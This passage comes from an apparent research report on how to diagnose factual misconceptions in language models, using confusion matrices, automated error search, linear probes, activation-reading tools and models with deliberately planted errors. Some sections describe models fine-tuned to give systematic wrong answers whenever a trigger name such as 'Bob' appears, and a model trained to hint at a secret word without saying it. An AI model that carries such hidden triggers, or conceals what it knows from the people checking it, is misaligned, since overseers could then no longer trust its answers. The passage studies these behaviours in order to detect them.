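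People who write concept inventories normally choose the wrong options in advance, whereas Siddiq and colleagues started from what the models had written. This matters because models may not share human errors. Their list overlapped a good deal with published lists of students' misconceptions, since students also overrate single defences and confuse different security goals. But the models also invented types of attack, such as "Distributed XSS", which people rarely do. An inventory built from students' errors would have no option for that mistake, so a model that has to pick an option may seem to hold a human misconception that it would never express unprompted. It seems better to ask open questions first and then use the model's own most common wrong answers as the wrong options.

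The 51 patterns are best treated as candidate misconceptions in this report's sense. Siddiq and colleagues describe them by type of task, not by model, and an error that appears in several answers is not necessarily one that a single model repeats when someone rewords the question.

### The confusion matrix

A confusion matrix organises wrong answers into a table, with a row for each right answer and a column for each answer the model gave. Suppose an investigator asks a model 100 questions about the work of each of four mathematicians and gets these (invented) results:

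| Right answer | Model answers Newton | Leibniz | Euler | Gauss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton | 95 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Leibniz | 30 | 65 | 3 | 2 |
| Euler | 4 | 1 | 90 | 5 |
| Gauss | 3 | 1 | 6 | 90 |

The model makes 60 errors, and half of them credit Newton with something Leibniz did. It makes the reverse error only twice, so the confusion is mostly one-way rather than a general failure to tell the two men apart. By contrast, the model credits Euler with Gauss's work about as often as it credits Gauss with Euler's. Direction also matters when correcting the errors, and someone who fixes the Leibniz ones should check afterwards that the model still credits Newton with his own work.

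Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, built a matrix of this kind for human values. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which he arranged in a circle with compatible values side by side and competing ones opposite. They showed models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each value, and asked which value each text expressed most clearly, and for a second and third choice. Across 20 models, the first choice was right 68.3% of the time, and the right value was among the three choices 89.2% of the time.

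When the first choice was wrong, the right value came second or third in 67.7% of cases. Two random picks from the nine remaining values would include it 22% of the time. So even when the models chose the wrong value, they usually ranked the right one among the likeliest answers.

Eight confusions recurred across models. The table shows three that ran mostly one way and one that ran both ways.

| Right value | Models' wrong choice | How often | Reverse error |
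|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism (the welfare of all people and nature) | Benevolence (the welfare of close others) | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation (novelty and excitement) | Hedonism (pleasure) | 18.2% | 14.5% |

Chetvergov and colleagues looked at six common errors and read the 62 texts on which at least half the models had made the same one. In the Universalism cases, the models mostly misread concern for everyone as kindness between individuals.

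One-way errors don't cancel out when someone adds up the answers. The models' choices overstated openness to change, one of Schwartz's groups of values, by 4.91 percentage points. Similarly, a history of mathematics compiled from the invented model's answers would give Newton too much credit.

These results are about how models interpret texts, so they apply to remembered facts only by analogy. The models also saw just the names of the values, while the human annotators had a guide with definitions and examples. Some of the confusion may therefore come from the everyday meanings of words like "benevolence", and adding definitions to the prompt might remove that part.

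### How far the wrong answer is from the right one

The distance between a model's wrong answer and the correct one can help to separate a near miss from a wild guess. On Schwartz's circle of values, 50.9% of the errors were values next to the correct one, compared with the 24.4% expected from the models' general preferences for certain labels.

Medicine offers a much larger map. SNOMED CT is a standard list of clinical concepts, each with a numerical code, arranged from general to specific. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to assign these codes to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. When a model gave a real code for the wrong concept, they measured

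distance = steps up from the wrong concept to the nearest ancestor it shares with the right one + steps down to the right one.

If a model answers "adverse reaction" when the right concept is "adverse reaction to drug", which is directly below it in the hierarchy, the distance is 1. If it confuses two kinds of pneumonia that have the same parent, the distance is 2. A heart disorder and a skin procedure would be much further apart, because their paths meet only near the top.

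Born and colleagues also found that the wrong concepts were about as likely to be too specific as too general, though GPT-5.2 tended to choose concepts one level too general in two of its four set-ups. Paths were shortest on average when the models received the exact phrases to code. Born and colleagues suggest that the phrase itself indicates how much detail the answer needs.

A count of steps is a rough measure, because some branches of medicine are more finely divided than others. It also leaves out codes that don't exist. Even with the exact phrases supplied, between 13.6% and 19.3% of the models' codes were not in the current US edition of SNOMED CT. A further 41% to 56% were real but wrong. Some of those may not be confusions between concepts, since a model could identify the right concept for "mean corpuscular volume" and still give the wrong code. Asking for the concept's name as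 well as its code would help distinguish confused concepts from wrongly recalled codes.

Born and colleagues also gave partial credit for near misses by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. This raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on the supplied phrases from 12.4% to 40.4%. But unrelated medical terms usually have somewhat similar embeddings too, so part of that rise would probably appear even if the errors were random.

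### Names with more than one owner

Some apparent confusions come from ambiguous questions. "When was Boeing born?" makes sense only if "Boeing" means the founder rather than the company. A model may store correct facts about both and still answer about the wrong one.

Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested whether models mix up entities that share a name. They used 49 names that belong to both a company and something else, such as Apple, Amazon, Tesla and Disney. They first checked that each of six models could describe both meanings. Then they asked for a detail that fits only one, such as a founding year or a date of birth, and scored only whether the answer was about the right meaning, not whether the detail was correct. To find which meaning each model favoured, they also asked it to group the names without guidance.

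| Question | Favoured reading is right | Other reading is right |
|---|---|---|
| Name only ("founding year of Apple") | 85.4% | 74.5% |
| Name and type ("founding year of company Apple") | 99.0% | 85.1% |

Overall, the models chose the right reading 85.3% of the time. They tended to prefer the more popular reading, which Sedova and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia page views. When asked for a date of birth, none of the models recognized Boeing as a person, but they did recognize Tesla and Disney as people, who are better known than the companies. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest did best, so newer ones may make fewer of these errors.

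The second row of the table is the useful one for diagnosis. If adding "company" or a first name fixes the answer, the model had the fact but misinterpreted the question. Changing its weights would then be the wrong remedy and could do harm, because editing methods such as ROME use the subject's name to find the fact to change, and the company and the man are both called Boeing. The errors that remain after the hint are harder to explain. When asked for the date of birth of "a person Boeing", one model answered that Boeing was not a person, although it had passed the check for knowledge of him.

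### How well-known facts crowd out lesser-known ones

Popularity can also distort an answer when the names are different. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* that models merge separate facts into false ones even when every statement in their training text is true. They called this knowledge overshadowing. When a question contains several conditions, the model gives too much weight to one and neglects another. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) describes it as competition between dominant and subordinate knowledge that share a background.

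*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, a follow-up by much the same group (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), describes asking DeepSeek-V3 who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", a paper by Yi Tay. The model named Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. The words "scaling laws" had apparently outweighed the rest of the title. Models may credit Newton with the integral sign for a similar reason, since "calculus" appears so often with his name.

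To study the effect under control, they trained models from scratch on artificial statements made of random tokens. One group of m statements shared most of its tokens with a smaller group of n statements, but a distinguishing token led to a different answer. They then measured

R = P(common answer | rare question) / P(common answer | common question).

If a model gives the common answer 90% of the time when it is right and 45% of the time when it is wrong, R is 0.5. With P = m/n for the relative popularity of the two groups, the results fitted

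R = α log(P / P_c),

where α and P_c are constants. Going from a ratio of 2:1 to 20:1 therefore raises R as much as going from 5:1 to 50:1. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since an error rate can't rise for ever. R also rose with the logarithm of the length of the shared text relative to the distinguishing part. For instance, when they asked GPT-4o about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, it correctly gave the cat no chance of being alive. When they described the box at greater length, it said 50%.

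Formulas fitted to the artificial data predicted error rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary language with an average relative error of 8.0%. But those models also learned invented facts in known proportions. Nobody can count every mention of Newton and Leibniz in a commercial model's training text, so the formulas can't yet predict which real facts such a model will confuse.

Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found more overshadowing in larger models, up to 13 billion parameters. This seems to conflict with Sedova and colleagues' result on ambiguous names, where larger models did better. But Zhang and colleagues held the training data fixed while varying model size, whereas the models Sedova and colleagues compared also differed in training.

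Their method for detecting overshadowing removes part of the question and compares the answer probabilities before and after. For example, an investigator could shorten "Who introduced the integral sign in calculus?" to "Who introduced calculus?" If the probability of "Newton" hardly changes, the model was probably answering the broader question in both cases. Subtracting the log probabilities for the shortened question from those for the full question can also bring out the neglected answer. On their own test set, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5% without changing its weights. If the subtraction recovers the right answer, the model probably already held the fact, though the method could also favour a name merely because it fits the deleted words.

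### Searching for errors automatically

Wikipedia alone has far too many paragraphs to test them all, so an investigator has to choose where to look. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents Stochastic Error Ascent (SEA), a method for searching a collection of 28.8 million of these paragraphs. SEA relies on the idea that if a model fails on one subject, it will probably fail on similar ones.

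1. The search starts with 40 random paragraphs. GPT-4o writes and rewords multiple-choice questions about each, 25 per paragraph.
2. The model under test answers them. A paragraph on which it gets more than half the questions wrong becomes a "source error".
3. The search looks for articles whose summaries resemble the source errors, and then for the most similar paragraphs within those articles. It draws the next 40 paragraphs from these.
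4. It links each source error to the later failures it led to, and drops any source whose later finds have an average error rate below one half.
5. It repeats the process until the budget runs out. In the main experiment, that meant 20 rounds and 20,000 questions per model.

The share of wrong answers rose quickly over the early rounds and then levelled off. When Song and colleagues chose paragraphs at random, the share barely rose. This is decent evidence that errors cluster by subject, though some clusters may be obscure topics.

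Song and colleagues compared SEA with AutoBencher, which builds difficult tests by retrieving pages related to a chosen topic. Across eight models and equal numbers of questions, the average error rate was 38% with SEA and 30% with AutoBencher, a relative increase of 26.7%. Each error cost about a ninth as much to find with SEA. They also reported that SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, in which a model invents its own test tasks, at 1/599 of the cost per error. That comparison is hard to interpret because they counted failed tasks for Automated Capability Discovery and failed paragraphs for SEA, and a single task may cover much more material than a paragraph.

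GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini had overlapping clusters of errors in culture and the arts. Qwen2.5-72B and two other models had overlapping clusters in health and the natural sciences. A language model that summarised two of the clusters identified trouble with dates in both. All the tested models are from early 2025 or before, so these weak spots are probably outdated.

SEA finds subjects on which a model does badly, but it doesn't identify false beliefs. A model that knows nothing about a subject and guesses among four options will be wrong 75% of the time, which is more than enough for SEA to count a paragraph as a source error. To find false beliefs, the investigator has to look at which wrong answers the model gives, preferably by asking the same questions without answer options, and enter them in a confusion matrix.

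### Real patterns, chance and faulty answer keys

Suppose a model gets nine four-option questions about Leibniz wrong and chooses Newton in eight of them. If it had picked at random among the three wrong options each time, the probability of choosing Newton at least eight times would be about one in a thousand. So chance is a poor explanation, provided the questions are about different facts. Nine rewordings of one question would count as a single error.

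Yet the model may just say "Newton" whenever it is unsure. It would then also credit him with Euler's and Gauss's work, and would have no special confusion about Leibniz. Chetvergov and colleagues controlled for this by shuffling each model's wrong answers 10,000 times. Each shuffle preserved the number of errors on each correct answer and the number of times the model wrongly gave each label, and changed only which wrong labels were paired with which correct answers. They counted a confusion as real if it occurred more often than expected from the shuffles.

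This changes which confusions stand out. Models mistook Universalism for Benevolence about twice as often as they mistook Tradition for Conformity. But they made so many errors on Universalism that many of them landed on Benevolence in the shuffles too. The Tradition error was more surprising, occurring 4.48 times as often as expected.

Ten values give 90 possible one-way confusions. Testing each at the usual 5% level would produce four or five false alarms on average, so Chetvergov and colleagues used a stricter threshold. Sixteen confusions passed it in the pooled data, and eight of those also recurred consistently across models. Six of the eight remained significant whichever model family the researchers left out, and the other two did so in all but one case.

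A faulty answer key can create a pattern that passes all these tests, because the model's answers will keep conflicting with the same mistake in the key. In the values study, two independent annotators chose the same label for only 62.4% of the texts. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 611 texts where both annotators agreed with the reference answer. All eight confusions remained, and accuracy rose only slightly, to 70.6%, so bad labels don't seem to explain the main result.

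The medical key is harder to trust. Born and colleagues relabelled the data with medical coding software sold by their employer, Emtelligent, and they acknowledge that this favours their own system. They then used a small language model to remove doubtful labels, but it also removed some valid ones, such as "vomiting" in the phrase "no vomiting". A distance of one or two steps may therefore reflect a difference in labelling style.

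For SEA, five students checked 1,000 of the generated questions against the source paragraphs and found every answer supported. This does not rule out errors in Wikipedia or questions with a second defensible option. Expert judgement can also be disputed. One of the 51 security patterns judged to be mistakes is treating division by zero as a vulnerability, but an attacker who can trigger a division by zero may be able to crash a service.

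If many models give the same answer and it doesn't match the answer key, they may share a misconception, perhaps because they learned from similar text. The key may also be wrong, so its answers to these questions are the first to check.

The evidence on how far models share errors is mixed. Song and colleagues tested each model on the questions that SEA had found for the others. Results from different model families were moderately correlated, at about 0.4 to 0.5. GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's results correlated at 0.917 on the questions found for GPT-4o, but at only 0.423 on those found for GPT-4o-mini. Correlated results don't establish a shared misconception, since two models can give different wrong answers to the same question.

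Chetvergov and colleagues compared the models' wrong answers and found that models from the same family had error patterns hardly more alike than models from different families (average similarity 0.634 versus 0.621). Individual models differed widely. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the Universalism texts as Benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B mistook Hedonism for Stimulation 71% of the time, while Granite-3.3-8B made the opposite mistake 66% of the time. A list of common confusions is a good source of questions, but anyone planning to correct a model needs to measure that model's own errors.

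## Reading beliefs from a model's internal activations

Questions, samples and confusion matrices all rely on what a model writes or the probabilities it gives to possible answers. An investigator with access to the model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads text. Each token has a list of these numbers, usually thousands long, which each layer of the network updates. Later layers use the activations to produce the answer, but not all the information in them necessarily affects it. A model that always answers "Newton" might still have activations that link the integral sign with Leibniz.

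### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is one of the simplest tools for reading activations. Building one takes four steps:

1. Collect statements whose truth is known, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Norway".
2. Run the model on each statement and save its activations at one layer and one token, often the last token of the statement or of the subject's name. Call this list of numbers h.
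3. Fit a list of weights w, known as the probe's direction, and a constant b, so that true statements score high and false ones score low.
4. Test the probe on a topic that did not appear in the training statements, such as the history of mathematics.

The score is

p = σ(w · h + b),

where w · h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

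Suppose a model had only two activations per token. Two true statements give (2, 1) and (3, 0), and two false ones give (0, 1) and (1, 2). Difference-in-means, a simple method for choosing a direction, subtracts the average of the false statements, (0.5, 1.5), from the average of the true ones, (2.5, 0.5). This gives w = (2, −1), and b = −2 puts the boundary halfway between the two averages. The investigator then runs "Newton introduced the integral sign" through the model and gets (2.5, 1), which scores σ(5 − 1 − 2) = σ(2), or about 0.88. "Leibniz introduced the integral sign" gives (1, 1.5) and scores σ(−1.5), or about 0.18. These scores would support the diagnosis of a misconception. If the scores were reversed and the model still answered "Newton", it might hold the right fact without using it.

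A probe's results depend heavily on which layer it reads. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that early layers held little information, while probes on late layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to answer instead of what was true. They therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe achieves at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over guessing. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. If the best layer reaches 0.90, their rule takes the earliest layer with at least 0.88.

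### What a probe may really be measuring

A probe's main weakness is that it learns whatever separates the statements with different labels, which may not be what the model treats as true. In ordinary text, "Paris" occurs more often with "France" than with "Norway", so a probe could learn to measure how familiar a pairing is. It would then give a high score to almost any sentence that mentions Newton and calculus. Labels that repeat a popular mistake cause a similar problem, because the probe may learn what people tend to say.

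A probe that detects the right information may not show whether the model uses it. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023) point out in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* that activations can encode a fact without that fact influencing the text the model generates.

Researchers can control for these problems in several ways. They can repeat the procedure on a model with random weights, which has learned nothing, and check whether the probe does just as well. They can also compare the fitted direction with random directions in the real model. Mallen and colleagues drew ten million random directions, reversed any that ranked the training statements the wrong way round, and found that fairly informative directions were not especially rare. Testing the probe on new topics helps to rule out clues specific to one topic.

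Researchers test whether the model uses a direction by adding it to the activations or removing it, then checking whether the answer changes more than it does with a random direction. This is the strongest of the controls, but a large enough change can produce activations that would never occur in normal use. A changed answer in that case is weak evidence about how the model normally arrives at its answers.

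### Detecting an error from the subject's activations

Hernandez and colleagues tried to detect factual errors with a method called REMEDI. They tested it mainly on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, so the results are now mostly of historical interest, but the controls are unusually informative.

REMEDI converts a phrase such as "is located in London" into a direction d = W h_attr + b, where h_attr is the model's own activations for the phrase. Hernandez and colleagues trained W and b so that adding d to the activations for "London Bridge" would make the model write about a bridge in London. On CounterFact, adding the direction for a new fact made the model prefer that fact 98.2% of the time, compared with 80.2% when the prompt stated it.

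The same directions can serve as a detector. For the integral sign, the investigator would compute one direction from "was introduced by Leibniz" and another from "was introduced by Newton". The detector predicts an error if

h_entity · d_Newton > h_entity · d_Leibniz,

where h_entity holds the activations for "integral sign". Hernandez and colleagues did this for facts in CounterFact, comparing the true answer with the false one from the data set, and checked the predictions against GPT-J's own output.

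| Method | F1 | φ |
|---|---|---|
| REMEDI | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Probe trained on true facts | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Probe trained on the model's preferred answers | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| REMEDI on a model with random weights | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Detector trained on labelled errors | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The random model beats REMEDI on F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of errors found. But F1 leaves out the correct answers that a detector recognises, so a useless detector can still get a respectable score. If half of a model's answers were wrong and the detector flagged half of all answers at random, its F1 would be 0.5. The φ coefficient is a correlation that counts correct answers as well as errors, and random flagging would score zero on it. REMEDI clearly beats the random model on φ, so it does pick up something that GPT-J learned in training. Its φ of 0.26 is still weak,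 and Hernandez and colleagues themselves say that the method is not very accurate.

In the last row of the table, a detector given many labelled examples of GPT-J's mistakes could predict new ones almost perfectly, but it doesn't identify the false answer. Predicting that the model would go wrong seems to have been much easier than telling from the subject's activations which fact it had wrong.

### How much a model knows about an entity

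A probe can also estimate how well a model knows an entity before anyone writes a question about it. Gottesman and Geva (2024) built one called KEEN in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*. They gave a model the words "This document describes" followed by the entity's name. They took the activations at the last token of the name from three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way through the network, then rescaled and averaged them into one list z. KEEN's estimate is σ(θ · z). They fitted the weights θ to match the share of questions about each entity that the model answered correctly. Pythia 12B answered 67% of its questions about George Washington correctly, so the target for his name was 0.67.

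The data covered 3,472 entities with about five questions each, and KEEN was tested on entities it had not seen in training. Across six models, its estimates correlated with the models' accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68. Even the highest correlation accounts for less than half of the variation between entities (0.68² ≈ 0.46), but these correlations are well above the 0.25 to 0.32 that Gottesman and Geva got from Wikipedia page views. So the activations contained information beyond how famous an entity is, at least as measured by page views.

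KEEN was trained only on short questions, but its estimates also correlated at about 0.6 with the factual accuracy of whole biographies that the models wrote. When Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned LLaMA2 on Wikipedia articles about certain entities, the estimates for those entities rose, while the estimates for others tended to fall.

KEEN is less useful for diagnosing misconceptions because it gives one number for everything the model knows about an entity. A low number for Leibniz could mean that the model has no facts about him or that it has false ones. A model that knows his life well but credits his notation to Newton could get a fairly high number. KEEN is better suited to deciding which entities to ask the model more questions about.

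Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, went a step further and looked for the internal signal that an entity is familiar. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b,

where almost all of the a's are zero. The hope is that each direction, or feature, stands for one property that a person could name.

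"Do I Know This Entity?" sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs into two groups: those for which the Gemma 2 models could recall at least two facts, and those for which they got every answer wrong. It then looked for features that were active on one group and inactive on the other. One feature responded to known names such as Michael Jordan. Another responded to "Michael Joordan" and to "Turquoise Submarine", a nonexistent Beatles song. The same two features separated known from unknown entities in all four categories.

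When they then strengthened the "unknown" feature on 100 questions about unknown entities, the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model declined to answer nearly every time. Removing the feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. When they strengthened the "known" feature, the model invented details about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The "unknown" feature seems to work by weakening the attention that normally carries facts from the entity's name to the end of the question. However, the changes used to strengthen the features were about twice the size of the model's normal activations, and the effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

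If this account is right, it offers one explanation of how a model can answer confidently without having learned the fact. Leibniz and the integral sign are both familiar, so nothing would trigger a refusal even if the model had never learned how they are connected.

### Hidden knowledge

Can the activations contain a right answer that no amount of questioning would bring out? Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set up a direct comparison. They start by defining knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a given question and way of scoring answers,

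K = (pairs in which the right answer outscores the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer).

An external scoring function uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal one can also use its activations. If an internal function gives a higher K over a set of facts than any external function, the model has hidden knowledge of those facts.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions concerning spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, added the right one if it was missing, and had another model grade them all. The external scores were the probability of writing the answer, that probability corrected for the answer's length, and P(true), in which the model judges a proposed answer. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activations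 for the question and answer. They trained the probe on separate facts, and mostly on questions that the model answered correctly, so that it would learn how the model represents a right answer instead of learning new facts.

In one example of related-entity confusion, Gemma 2 9B usually answers BMW when asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

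| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(true) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probe ranks the right answer higher in all eight, although the model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

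The probe had a higher K than any external score in all twelve combinations of model and relation, by 40% on average. This is a relative increase, for example from 0.50 to 0.70, and does not mean that 40% of the models' facts were hidden. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

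An investigator who asks a model the same question a thousand times and never gets the answer "Leibniz" can't conclude that the model lacks the fact. It helps to supply the right answer and ask the model to judge it, since P(true) was the best external score in every setting. This can also fail, as in the Volvo example, where the model gave "BMW Group" and "Volvo Buses" the same P(true).

The three models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly on average when they took the single most likely token at each step. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples, accuracy rose to 23.7%, and when they made sure the samples included the right answer, it reached 32.0%. The gain from 21.2% to 32.0% is equal to about a seventh of the original errors. For most of the questions the models got wrong in this rather difficult set, the probe didn't prefer the right answer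 either.

The size of the gap also depends on which external scores the probe is compared with. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on about 2,000 questions but used the model's probabilities with little adjustment, and they asked each question in only one wording. Better prompts, or a classifier trained on the external signals, might close part of the gap. Their definition of knowledge also leaves out related facts, so a model could have perfect knowledge by that definition and still not treat the B58 as a bus in its other answers.

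### Models with errors put there on purpose

Researchers know the cause of errors they plant, so they can also use them to check whether a method for reading beliefs finds the cause of a mistake. Mallen and colleagues did this with "quirky" models, which they fine-tuned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it would call 12 + 25 = 47 true. They made 96 quirky models from eight base models and twelve tasks.

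The hardest test trained probes only on easy questions with Alice's name and applied them to hard questions with Bob's. A probe that followed the model's output would reproduce Bob's errors. Mallen and colleagues measured how far each probe got from there to the truth:

share of gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor came from a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. Mallen and colleagues report an average of 0.53 for the floor and 0.87 for the ceiling. Their best probe compared the activations after two versions of each prompt, one ending in the true answer and one in the false answer. It reached 0.79, about 75% of the way from the floor to the ceiling, so these models still represented the truth when answering as Bob. Results varied by task, and on SciQ, a set of science questions, the same probe recovered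 only 40% of the gap.

The experiment also tested probes trained without truth labels, which might avoid the problem described earlier. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to about one. It still needed some labels to determine which end of the direction meant "true". CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions and 15% when trained on all the questions. On Mistral 7B, varying the prompt style cut its result from 67% to roughly zero. Probes trained with labels were mostly much less affected by varied prompts.

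However, the truth is easier to recover from quirky models than from models with real misconceptions. Quirky models were trained to give the right answer in half of the situations, so they had to retain it. A model that has only ever read that Newton introduced the integral sign never learned the right answer, so a probe can't recover it from the model's activations.

Internal methods do not always have an advantage over plain questioning. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They could work out the word from the model's internals, but plain questioning also worked.

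A planted error can also spread further than intended. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to make the same algebra mistakes as students. One of these mistakes is to multiply only the first term in a bracket, which turns 3(x + 3) = 15 into 3x + 3 = 15 and gives x = 4 instead of x = 2.

At first, the models solved at least 90% of the problems across 16 types of equation. As they learned a single misconception, their accuracy fell even on types where the mistake could not arise. Adding correct examples to the training data largely fixed this, in some cases with only one correct example for every four wrong ones, and the models still made the intended mistake where it applied.

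Training on ten misconceptions at once did no such damage. With 100 to 800 examples of each, the models learned to reproduce the mistakes on request, while their accuracy on ordinary problems rose from 93% to 98%. Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing many kinds of error helped the models tell right reasoning from wrong, but they did not test this hypothesis separately.

The training examples had to include the worked steps, since a wrong answer alone doesn't show which step went wrong. When the examples gave only the wrong final answer, the models reproduced the intended misconception less than 30% of the time, even after 1,600 examples.

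These are errors of method, so they may not behave like false beliefs about who invented what. Liu and colleagues also did not examine the models' activations. But their result helps explain the quirky models, where Alice's correct answers probably kept the error from spreading, as the correct examples did here. Where nothing has kept an error from spreading, an investigator should look for damage far from the original question. It is not yet known whether a probe would still find the truth in a model whose error had spread this way.

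### Putting activations into words

A probe can detect only the property that its training labels mark. Other methods are meant to show what the activations contain without researchers choosing a property in advance. The best-developed recent example is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It translates activations into a ranked list of words that those activations make the model more likely to use, now or later in the text.

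A small change to the activations at layer ℓ alters the activations in the final layer, and a table of derivatives called the Jacobian records by how much. The method averages this table over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ.

To read a particular list of activations h, the investigator computes

softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step, W_U is the matrix that turns its final activations into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging separates what the activations generally dispose the model to say from what they happen to do in one sentence. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and so assumes that all layers represent information in the same way. It works reasonably well near the end of the network and poorly near the start.

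The lens can pick up steps that never appear in the output. In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the copying, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Similarly, if a model wrongly credits the integral sign to Newton, the lens might show "Leibniz" in the middle layers, which would suggest that a more familiar name replaced the right answer.

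Interventions support the readings. In one case, the model had chosen a sport without naming it, and the lens showed "soccer". When the researchers replaced the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction, the model named rugby instead. Across many such trials, swapping lens directions put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. The researchers also split their representations of various concepts into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. Swapping the readable part worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder, although the readable part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the representation's variance.

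The lens covers only words that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, so an uncommon surname may not show up, though extensions exist for longer phrases. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage in the past tense, it got the tense right although "past" never appeared in the readings. The word did appear when the model had to answer a question about the time of the events. The model may therefore still encode the fact when "Leibniz" is missing from the list, and "Leibniz" may be listed only as a candidate answer.

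The lens may also be useful for checking probes. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses it to describe a direction instead of the activations for a particular text, by finding a small set of words whose lens directions add up to roughly that direction. Researchers could apply the same method to the direction of a supposed truth probe. If the words were about fame or frequency, the probe would probably be measuring familiarity.

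Another approach is to train a separate decoder to interpret activations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) names two such methods, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, and proposes an alternative that trains a second persona into the model itself, with direct access to the model's internal states. All three methods involve further training, so they need the same controls as a probe. A decoder that knows some history of mathematics could answer "Leibniz" from its own knowledge, whatever the activations contain. Models with planted errors would be a good test for this, because a decoder that relied on its own knowledge would give the true answer instead of the planted one.

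## Telling missing knowledge from false belief

Sampled answers, neighbouring questions and probes each give partial evidence about why a model answers "Newton" when asked who introduced the integral sign. An investigator has to combine this evidence into a diagnosis to choose a repair. The part of diagnosis where researchers have made the most progress is working out whether the model contains the right answer at all.

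### Errors with and without the right answer

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, divided hallucinations, their term for false answers, into two types. In an HK− error, the model lacks the right answer. In an HK+ error, it answers wrongly even though it gives the right answer when the prompt is slightly different. (H stands for hallucination and K for knowledge.)

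They studied three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 30,000 questions from each of two general-knowledge sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The sorting took three steps:

1. They asked each question six times, after three worked examples. One answer took the most likely token at every step, and the other five were samples at a temperature of 0.5.
2. If none of the six contained the reference answer, they labelled the question HK−. If all six did, they counted the fact as known. They set aside the questions in between, which made up about 5%.
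3. They asked the known questions again with a different prompt. If the model now answered wrongly, they labelled the error HK+.

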